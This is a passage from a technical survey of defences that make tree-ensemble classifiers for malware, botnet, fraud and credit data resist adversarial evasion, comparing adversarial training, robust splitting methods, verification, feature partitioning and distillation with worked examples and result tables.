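Retraining stopped about nine in ten of the successful attacks on the loan forest and about three in ten on the phishing forest. It barely helped the malware forest, where the number of successful attacks fell from about 514 to 493. The botnet forest was already hard to evade, and three fewer flows evaded it after retraining.

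The larger budget may explain some of the failures. In the byte example, training on copies with 64 extra bytes gave no protection against flows with 128 extra bytes. Without a second test at the training budget, we cannot tell whether retraining failed on malware or protected only against small changes. Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that MoEvA2 examples hardly helped a malware forest, but they tested the forest on real altered programs. Simonetto and colleagues generated their training and test examples with the same method, so a lack of realism cannot fully explain the failure in their experiment.

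The loan result also needs some caution. The original forest's area under the ROC curve was only 0.72, so it struggled to separate good applicants from bad ones even without an attack. A retrained forest would also show a low attack success rate if it simply rejected many more applicants. The paper's comparison of the retrained forests gives only success rates, so it does not show whether this happened.

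### Training on one attack and facing another

Simonetto and colleagues also compared two attacks, MoEvA2 and C-PGD, on a neural network that scores loan applications. C-PGD follows the network's gradient while trying to satisfy the constraints. The two sets of training copies were the same size and came from the same original applications.

| Altered examples in training | Success of C-PGD | Success of MoEvA2 |
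|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85% | 97.48% |
| C-PGD | 8.78% | 94.90% |
| MoEvA2 | 2.70% | 85.20% |

Training on copies from the stronger attack protected better against both attacks than training on copies from C-PGD, the weaker one. A developer who trains on the fastest attack may therefore get little protection, even against that attack.

Part of the benefit of retraining was that it slowed the attack. MoEvA2 needed 12 generations to succeed on 84% of applications against the undefended network, and about 100 against a network retrained on examples the attack had generated. A test that stopped after 12 generations would have made retraining look much more effective than it was. An attacker who must pay for each query, or who risks discovery with each attempt, may give up before reaching 100 generations, but one with a copy of the model can keep searching.

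Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, ran a broader comparison on loan data from the same lender, Lending Club. They trained logistic regression and two kinds of neural network on each of four attacks and tested every model on all four. Training on one gradient attack protected well against other gradient attacks but only weakly against random corruption of the inputs. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced protection and preserved performance on unaltered data.

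In malware detection, *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) reports that training a neural network on gradient-based examples gave little protection against attacks that changed real programs. Adversarial training slightly raised the network's accuracy on unaltered programs, but this may be because the hardened versions were trained for 15 more iterations than the original.

Neither study included tree ensembles. The main lesson probably still applies to tree ensembles, since added copies give a tree no information about regions they do not reach. Direct evidence from gradient-boosted malware detectors would be more useful, but Simonetto and colleagues used a random forest for malware and *How to Train your Antivirus* used a neural network.

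### Repeated attack and retraining

A defender can go through the cycle of attack and retraining in private before releasing a detector, and real attackers will continue it afterwards.

Each round adds copies where the current model is weakest. In the byte example, the three rounds moved the threshold by 18, 9 and 4.5 bytes, to 196.5 bytes. The gain halved each time because each round left less space between the malicious copies and the benign flows. Gains can therefore level off quickly against a single attack method with a fixed budget. Li and colleagues tested the loop on models other than tree ensembles, and it usually finished within 20 rounds.

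The gains level off only for the attack used in training. If the attacker in the example raises the padding from 64 to 128 bytes, the four flows have 233 to 258 bytes. The tree labels every flow above 196.5 bytes benign, so all four evade it, and the defender has to start again with larger copies.

The timing usually favours the attacker. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* points out that an antivirus company must first collect enough altered malware to retrain on, which gives the malware time to spread. When the company releases its update, the attacker can get a copy and adapt to it immediately. Retraining the attacker's network took much less time than the original training.

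Searching for realistic examples can also be slow for the defender. The overdraft attack took about 24 days to process 4,000 requests on a server with about six cores, or nearly nine minutes per request. Ten rounds of that size would take about eight months. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Data with Attack Propagation*, Melo and colleagues (2023) see this computing time as a reason to build robustness in early. They argue that a card-fraud model that withstands attacks would spare its operators frequent and costly retraining on new data.

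Adversarially trained classifiers still need new data, because ordinary software and traffic also change. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same programs and tested them on programs collected five years later, in four-month periods. Detectors using expert-designed features held up better than most deep networks, both over time and under attack. Many of the deep networks did well only shortly after deployment.

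A defender has to update both the benign and the malicious training examples, because new benign software may occupy regions of feature space that the model has learned to flag, and altered copies of old malware may no longer resemble current attacks. The defender also has to make altered copies of the new malware and keep the earlier copies so that old evasions do not start working again.

Each round of added copies changes the class balance. If 5% of the original examples are malicious and each round adds one copy of each malicious example, the malicious share reaches 37% after ten rounds. False alarms are likely to rise with every round unless the defender reweights the data or resets the cut-off, so the defender needs to check each new model on current benign data.

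Each round also needs a test at more than one attack strength. Ponte and colleagues measure the detection rate as the attacker's budget grows from a few bytes to several megabytes, and average over that range. A detector that fails after a change of a few bytes then scores much lower than one that fails only after a very large change, although both would score zero if tested only at the largest budget.

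Finally, the defender should keep at least one attack method out of training. If the copies include examples from every available attack, good results on those attacks no longer indicate how the detector will respond to an unfamiliar one.

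## Defences that do not add examples

A developer can change the training algorithm instead of the training data. The best-studied method is robust splitting, which scores each possible split by its worst-case result under the allowed alterations to the input. Other defences limit how many trees an altered feature can affect, or replace the labels "malicious" and "benign" with probabilities.

### How robust splitting scores a threshold

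Chen and colleagues developed robust splitting for single trees, random forests and boosted trees. For each candidate threshold, the algorithm takes four steps:

1. Find the examples that the attacker could push across the threshold.
2. Keep all the other examples on their own side.
3. Place the movable examples on whichever sides make the split look worst.
4. Score the split on that arrangement.

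It then picks the split with the best worst-case score.

Take the byte-count example, with four malicious flows of 105 to 130 bytes and four benign flows of 200 to 230. If the attacker can add up to 64 bytes to each malicious flow, three of the possible thresholds score as follows:

| Threshold | Malicious flows that can cross | Ordinary Gini impurity | Worst-case Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
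| 165 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 197 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 205 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Ordinary training scores thresholds of 165 and 197 bytes equally. But padding can move all four malicious flows past 165, onto the same side as the benign ones, which gives an impurity of 0.5, the same as not splitting at all. Padding can't move any malicious flow past 194 bytes, so the threshold of 197 still separates the two classes perfectly.

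However, Chen and colleagues' algorithm would not find 197 here, because it tries only the midpoints between neighbouring training examples. The best midpoint is 205, which stops the attack but flags the benign flow of 200 bytes. Augmentation finds 197 because the added copies create new midpoints.

*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) avoids this problem by trying thresholds just beyond where the attacker can move each training example. If several neighbouring thresholds are equally good, the method takes the middle one. The same rule gives a threshold of 197 when the attacker can only pad malicious flows.

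Robust splitting also avoids the gap that the +128 copies left between two thresholds. With a budget of 128 bytes, the attacker can push every malicious flow across any of the midpoints, so the worst-case impurity is 0.5 at all of them. Splitting on bytes therefore doesn't help, and the algorithm uses another feature if one does, such as the number of reply packets.

### Finding the worst arrangement

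The algorithm does not have to try all of the roughly one million ways to place 20 movable examples, because Gini impurity depends only on how many examples of each class end up on each side of the split. If ten of the 20 are malicious and ten are benign, there are 11 × 11 = 121 possible combinations of counts.

Chen and colleagues proved that when a split is scored by Gini impurity or information gain, a similar measure, an attacker harms it most by making the fractions of each class on the left as equal as possible. If half the malicious flows and half the benign flows go left, the split does not help distinguish the classes.

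Boosted trees are harder because the score depends on each example's current error, so counting examples is not enough. Chen and colleagues check only four arrangements: the movable examples all stay where they are, all go left, all go right, or all swap sides.

This shortcut can miss the worst case. Suppose the attacker in the byte example can add up to 128 bytes, and the four-case check uses Gini impurity at a threshold of 215. Each side of the split has two benign flows. If all four malicious flows are on the same side, the impurity is 0.333, so the split looks useful. But if the attacker moves only two of the malicious flows, each side has two malicious and two benign flows, and the impurity rises to 0.5.

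*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) replaces the four cases with a greedy search that takes the movable examples one at a time and puts each on the side that makes the score worse. At the threshold of 215, the search alternates between the sides and finds the true worst case. Across four datasets, it found a more damaging arrangement than the four-case check in 88% to 99.7% of the splits it evaluated.

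GROOT goes back to Gini impurity and calculates the worst case efficiently. Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, report that it trains about a hundred times faster than TREANT, an earlier and more flexible method. GROOT also has a setting that balances accuracy for ordinary users against robustness to attackers. The developer specifies how far an attacker can change each feature.

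### TREANT and the finished tree

A training algorithm chooses each split before the branches below it exist, but the attacker targets the finished tree. A split added later can therefore give the attacker a better option than the one used to choose the earlier split.

Calzavara and colleagues show this with seven examples whose target values are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The loss is the sum of squared errors. The attacker can move only the example with target 0 across the first split, from the left leaf to the right one.

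| Tree | Left prediction | Right predictions | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| Robust split | −1.5 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Right side split again | −1.5 | 1 and 2 | 3.75 |
| Right side split again, with a constraint | −1.5 | 1.5 and 2 | 3 |

The robust split is chosen on the assumption that the attacker moves the example to the right, where its squared error is 1.6² = 2.56. After the second split, the same move puts the example in the leaf that predicts 1, where its error is only 1. The attacker does better by leaving the example on the left, where its error is 2.25. So the second split, which should have improved the tree, slightly increases the loss under attack.

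TREANT constrains the example's error to be at least as large on the right as on the left. The attacker then has no reason to change the attack, and the loss falls to 3. Calzavara and colleagues call this property attack invariance. Chen and colleagues' robust splitting has no such constraint.

TREANT also describes the attacker with a set of rules, which give more detail than a single budget for every feature. Each rule names a feature, the values to which the rule applies, the permitted change and its cost. The attacker can apply rules until a total budget runs out. For example, one rule for wine data lets the attacker raise alcohol by 0.5% if the level is below 11%, at a cost of 20 from a budget of up to 120. Rules can also cover categorical features and changes in only one direction.

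This flexibility makes training slow. According to *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021), TREANT runs an iterative solver for each split it learns.

### Comparison with ordinary training

Chen and colleagues compared boosted trees with and without robust splitting on eleven datasets. Five were small enough for Kantchelian and colleagues' exact attack. The last column shows how much more, on average, an input had to change to evade the robust trees than the ordinary ones.

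| Dataset | L-infinity budget in training | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, robust | Increase in evasion distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 4.92 times |
| Diabetes | 0.2 | 77.3% | 78.6% | 2.42 times |
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 96.4% | 97.8% | 2.02 times |
| cod-rna (genetic sequences) | 0.2 | 96.5% | 88.0% | 1.59 times |
| ijcnn1 (engine misfires) | 0.1 | 98.0% | 95.9% | 1.19 times |

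On each of the two medical datasets, the robust trees classified about two more test examples correctly than the ordinary trees did. On cod-rna, they made more than three times as many errors as the ordinary trees. Robust splitting can therefore reduce accuracy on clean data considerably, as augmentation can.

The MNIST result contrasts with that of adversarial boosting, which made trees on the same task easier to evade under L-infinity. Chen and colleagues suggest that the early trees are the cause. In adversarial boosting, weaknesses found late in training influence only the later trees, and the early trees stay in the ensemble. Robust splitting protects every tree, starting with the first round. However, Chen and colleagues also used an L-infinity budget in training, whereas adversarial boosting had trained on changes to at most 28 pixels, so the kind of alteration may explain much of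 the difference.

A model can also become more robust by rarely predicting one of the classes. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a random forest on ijcnn1 with their greedy method and nearly quadrupled its evasion distance. Its accuracy was 92.3%, but always predicting the larger class would have scored 90.5%. Its area under the ROC curve was only 0.75, and they acknowledge that the forest seldom predicted the smaller class.

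### Comparison with adversarial boosting

Calzavara and colleagues tested adversarial boosting, the four-case method and TREANT against the same attacker. Their version of adversarial boosting was stronger than the original because it searched exhaustively for the most damaging examples. They used three datasets, on personal income, wine quality and credit card defaults, and trained each model with the same attacker budget as in the test.

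The table gives the area under the ROC curve under attack for the smallest and largest budgets.

| Dataset | Budget | Adversarial boosting | Four-case robust splitting | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 0.902 | 0.883 | 0.897 |
| Income | 120 | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
| Wine | 20 | 0.824 | 0.795 | 0.821 |
| Wine | 120 | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit | 10 | 0.749 | 0.748 | 0.765 |
| Credit | 60 | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

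TREANT beat adversarial boosting in 12 of the 14 combinations of dataset and budget, and its advantage was largest against strong attackers. But adversarial boosting beat four-case robust splitting in 12 of the 14. Calzavara and colleagues describe the four-case method as consistently worse, although it did better on the income data at budgets of 60 and 90.

Accounting for the attacker in the split score therefore does not guarantee a better result than augmentation. Calzavara and colleagues attribute the four-case method's weakness to its rough approximation and lack of attack invariance. The test also used the rule-based attacker for which they had designed TREANT, whereas Chen and colleagues had designed the four-case method for L-infinity budgets.

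The type of ensemble may explain part of TREANT's lead. Calzavara and colleagues used TREANT in a random forest, while adversarial boosting produces boosted trees. In the same study, ordinary forests were more robust than ordinary boosted trees. On the wine dataset, an attacker with half the maximum budget reduced the area under the curve by 25.8% to 40.6% for boosted trees and by 15.5% to 28.4% for the forest.

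TREANT was less sensitive than adversarial boosting to a wrong guess about the attacker's budget. TREANT models trained with a much smaller budget than the attacker's were already close to their best robustness, while adversarial boosting needed a larger training budget. Calzavara and colleagues report only a slight loss of performance for TREANT on unaltered data.

### The 2025 comparison

Gerlach and colleagues compared the main methods on six datasets, with up to 10,000 examples from each. They tuned every model for both clean and adversarial accuracy. The L-infinity budgets were small, at 0.04 for Ionosphere and about 0.00015 for the fraud data. The table gives medians over seven runs, with training time in seconds on one processor core.

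| Method | Ionosphere: clean | Adversarial | Time | Fraud: clean | Adversarial | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 2.20 |
| Forest with random noise | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.33 | – | – | – |
| GROOT forest | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 2.51 |
| Forest, Chen and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 2.20 |
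| TREANT forest | 0.91 | 0.88 | 2,905 | – | – | – |
| Boosting, Andriushchenko and Hein | 0.92 | 0.90 | 36.4 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 2,823 |
| Boosted trees, Chen and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 3.14 |

GROOT gave nearly the best robustness on both datasets in a few seconds. TREANT took more than 5,000 times as long on Ionosphere and did no better. It could not finish within 48 hours on the three largest datasets, including the fraud data.

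The Ionosphere test set has only about 70 examples, so a difference of 0.04 amounts to about three examples. The fraud data has about 2,000 test examples, and the gap there between the ordinary forest and the GROOT forest is far too large to be chance. But Gerlach and colleagues report accuracy rather than recall, so it is unclear how much fraud the robust models detect.

On some datasets, robust methods barely improved on an ordinary forest tuned for robustness. On Adult, a dataset about personal income, the tuned forest had an adversarial accuracy of 0.84, compared with 0.85 for the best robust methods. Careful tuning is an easy first step before a developer installs special software.

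The only augmentation in this comparison was random noise. It matched two of the robust forests on Ionosphere, but on the German credit data, where noise had made the forest easier to evade, its adversarial accuracy was 19 percentage points below GROOT's. Gerlach and colleagues left out copies aimed at a model's weaknesses because they consider them redundant, since robust splitting already allows for such examples when it chooses a split. Their argument is reasonable if the split formula can describe everything the attacker does, but they did not test it.

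### Different costs for different features

Chen, Wang and colleagues let the developer set how far the attacker can increase and decrease each feature, whereas a single budget for all features treats them as equally easy to change. The developer rates each change as negligible, low, medium or high cost and allows larger changes in the lower categories.

They tested this on Twitter posts that link to spam sites through a chain of redirects. A spammer can easily use fewer hashtags, but shortening the geographical distance the chain covers is expensive because it would require buying or renting machines in particular places.

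The researchers then used an exact attack to find the smallest weighted total change in the features that evades each set of boosted trees. All features range from 0 to 1. A change of one unit counted as two for a low-cost feature and four for a medium-cost feature, and the attack could not change high-cost features.

| Training | Clean accuracy | False positive rate | Average cost to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
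| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| Four-case method, budget 0.03 for every feature | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| Four-case method, budget 0.05 | 94.51% | 7.27% | 0.133 |
| Four-case method, budget 0.1 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |
| Cost-aware, changes up to 0.08 | 98.24% | 2.05% | 0.099 |
| Cost-aware, changes up to 0.12 | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| Cost-aware, changes up to 0.32 | 93.85% | 9.62% | 0.034 |

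Chen, Wang and colleagues highlight the 10.6-fold increase in evasion cost, from 0.010 to 0.106. The four-case method with larger budgets raised this cost further, but it also flagged at least 7% of benign posts. The cost-aware model with changes up to 0.08 seems the better compromise, because it is harder to evade than the four-case model at 0.03 and has less than half the false positive rate.

Even so, this model would raise about 1,460 false alarms on the 71,070 benign test examples, compared with about 630 for the ordinarily trained model. The robust models were also much larger, with 150 trees up to 24 levels deep, while the ordinarily trained model had 30 trees up to 8 levels deep.

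The model trained against the strongest attacker, with changes up to 0.32, was worse than the other two cost-aware models on every measure in the table, including robustness. A developer therefore has to test several budgets instead of choosing the largest, as with the size of the copies in augmentation.

### What verification adds

Robust splitting evaluates one split at a time on the training examples, so it does not prove that the finished ensemble will resist an attack on a new input. Verification can prove this for a given prediction by showing that no allowed alteration of the input changes it. Developers can verify any tree ensemble, including one trained on altered copies.

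Andriushchenko and Hein showed how to compute the worst-case score exactly and quickly for an ensemble of stumps, which are trees with a single split. Each stump tests one feature, so the verifier can find the worst value of each feature separately and add up the resulting scores. In the two-tree ensemble from the discussion of attacks, the thresholds are 165 bytes and 10 seconds, and the malicious flow of 130 bytes and 4 seconds scores 1.5. If the attacker can add up to 30 bytes and 3 seconds, neither tree's output can change, which proves that the flow stays "malicious". If the attacker can add 50 bytes, the score can fall to −0.5, so evasion is possible.

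Deeper trees can test the same features in conflicting combinations, so Andriushchenko and Hein find the worst reachable leaf in each tree separately and add up those values. The true score cannot be lower than this sum. A positive sum therefore proves that the prediction is robust, but a negative sum is inconclusive because one input may not be able to reach all of the worst leaves.

For example, suppose two trees normally output +1, but one outputs −0.5 between 165 and 175 bytes and the other outputs −0.5 above 180 bytes. If an attacker can pad a 130-byte flow to at most 190 bytes, the sum of the two trees' worst outputs is −1. But no flow size falls in both ranges, so the true minimum of the sum is 0.5 and the flow is safe.

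Their training method minimises the loss calculated from these bounds, so it directly favours models whose predictions can be verified. On MNIST, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, they proved that at most 12.5% of the test images were misclassified or open to evasion. The limit was 23.2% on Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was 74.7% with a budget of 8/255, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

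Attacks give an upper bound on a detector's recall under attack, and proofs give a lower bound. For example, if a verifier proves that the detector will catch 900 of 1,000 malicious flows under attack, recall is at least 90%. If an attack evades the detector on another 60 flows and the remaining 40 are undecided, recall is at most 94%.

Gerlach and colleagues found that exact verification of GROOT forests took 10 to 100 times as long as training them, and that verification time rose steeply with the number and depth of trees. Boosted trees were generally faster to verify. Verification time matters most during tuning, when a developer may have to verify hundreds of candidate models.

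A proof also covers only the alterations in its assumptions, so it gives no protection if the defender's list of modifiable features is wrong.

### Limiting how many trees an attacker can affect

*Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2020) defends against an attacker who can change any b features by any amount. It divides the features at random into 2b + 1 groups and trains one tree on each. Each feature belongs to only one group, so changing b features can affect at most b trees and leaves at least b + 1 untouched.

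With b = 1, there are three trees. If all three are correct, an attacker who changes one vote still loses two to one. But if one tree is already wrong, changing one more vote is enough to make the ensemble wrong. The method guarantees that the attack leaves most trees unaffected, but some of those trees may already be wrong.

To improve accuracy, the researchers repeat the process with new random groups and combine the trees. They keep a set of trees only if it is more accurate than always predicting the larger class. After 100 rounds with b = 1, the forest has 300 trees, and the attacker can affect at most 100 of them. The forest's prediction is then certain to stay correct if more than 250 trees were correct before the attack.

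A more precise certificate looks at the trees each feature can really affect for a particular input:

1. Ignore the trees that already misclassify the input.
2. For each feature, count the remaining trees that test it on the input's path. Count increases and decreases separately, because the attacker cannot do both.
3. Find the b features that together affect the most trees.
4. Assume that all those trees change their votes. If the correct trees still have a majority, the prediction is safe.

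Suppose eight of nine trees are correct and b = 1. If no feature affects more than three of the eight, at least five correct votes remain, so the prediction is safe. If one feature affects four, the certificate fails, although a real attack might not change all four votes. Finding the set of features that affects the most correct trees is a version of the maximum coverage problem, which is slow to solve exactly, so the researchers use fast bounds.

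Calzavara and colleagues report that feature partitioning outperformed earlier defences on public datasets. It is harder to apply to network traffic, where one action can change several features. In the botnet data, adding outgoing bytes also changes four derived features. Protecting against five changed features takes 11 groups, which leaves about two of the 20 features for each tree. A developer could instead keep linked features in the same group, so that adding bytes affects only one tree per round, but the trees trained on that group would still be easy to fool.

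### Training a second forest on soft labels

In the botnet study, Apruzzese and colleagues proposed a defence called distillation. They train a random forest on the original labels, then record the share of its trees that vote "malicious" for each flow. If 69 of 100 trees do so, the flow's new label is 0.69. A second forest learns to predict these numbers, and the detector flags a flow if the prediction rounds to 1.

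The reasoning for training the second forest on soft labels is that they indicate which flows resemble both classes, whereas hard labels mark even a doubtful flow as entirely malicious or benign.

| Detector | Recall on unaltered flows | Recall on altered flows |
|---|---|---|
| Original forests | 0.9684 | 0.2573 |
| Forests retrained on altered flows | 0.9695 | 0.4987 |
| Distilled forests | 0.9751 | 0.5152 |

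Distillation did slightly better than retraining, even though the retrained forests had been trained on some of the altered test flows. Precision on unaltered traffic also rose, from 0.9774 to 0.9804, so the higher recall did not come from flagging more benign flows. Training took 87 seconds on average, compared with 32 for the original forest.

The distilled forests also had higher recall under large alterations. Their recall stayed between 46% and 61% as the increases grew from one unit to the maximum, while the original forests' recall varied between 11% and 45%.

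Soft labels may not explain the whole improvement. The second forest was a regressor, which predicts a number instead of a class, with its own tuned settings. Apruzzese and colleagues did not train the same regressor on hard labels for comparison. The first forest had also trained on all the malicious flows, including those later used for testing, so the soft labels it produced may have given the second forest a little information about the test data.

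The altered flows were also fixed in advance, and nobody searched the distilled forests for new weaknesses. This omission is serious because distillation for neural networks failed against stronger attacks, as Chen and colleagues point out. Apruzzese and colleagues dismiss one such attack as unrealistic because it assumes the attacker has complete control of the detector. But even an attacker who only guesses could try increases other than the nine fixed steps.

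### What augmentation can still do

Augmentation works with unmodified software, since a developer can add the copies to a table and train a standard random forest, XGBoost or LightGBM model. Robust splitting needs modified training code, which someone has to maintain. Several of the robust methods also handle only two classes, so Gerlach and colleagues had to train a separate model for each class on the three-class wine data. Augmentation can handle several attack types in one model.

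Augmentation can also use constraints that a split formula cannot express. GROOT and the cost-aware method give each feature its own range, and each TREANT rule changes one feature. As described, none of these methods recalculates derived features.

An attacker who can double the bytes or the duration of a 1,000-byte, 10-second flow can change its rate to anywhere from 50 to 200 bytes per second. If the developer enters the ranges for bytes, duration and rate separately, the training algorithm also accounts for impossible flows, such as 2,000 bytes in 10 seconds at 50 bytes per second. This may make the algorithm reject useful splits and the classifier raise more false alarms. A generator that recalculates the rate from each copy's bytes and duration produces only consistent copies.

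The changes an attacker can make to software may not fit any list of ranges. A tool that edits a real program and checks that it still runs can supply training examples even if nobody can write down how each edit changes thousands of features. Chen, Wang and colleagues leave the constraints on real objects to future work.

None of the studies above compares training on realistic altered copies with robust splitting on network traffic. A fair test would give both methods the same list of modifiable features, set their decision thresholds to give the same false positive rate, and generate new attacks against each trained model, using alterations that real traffic could contain.
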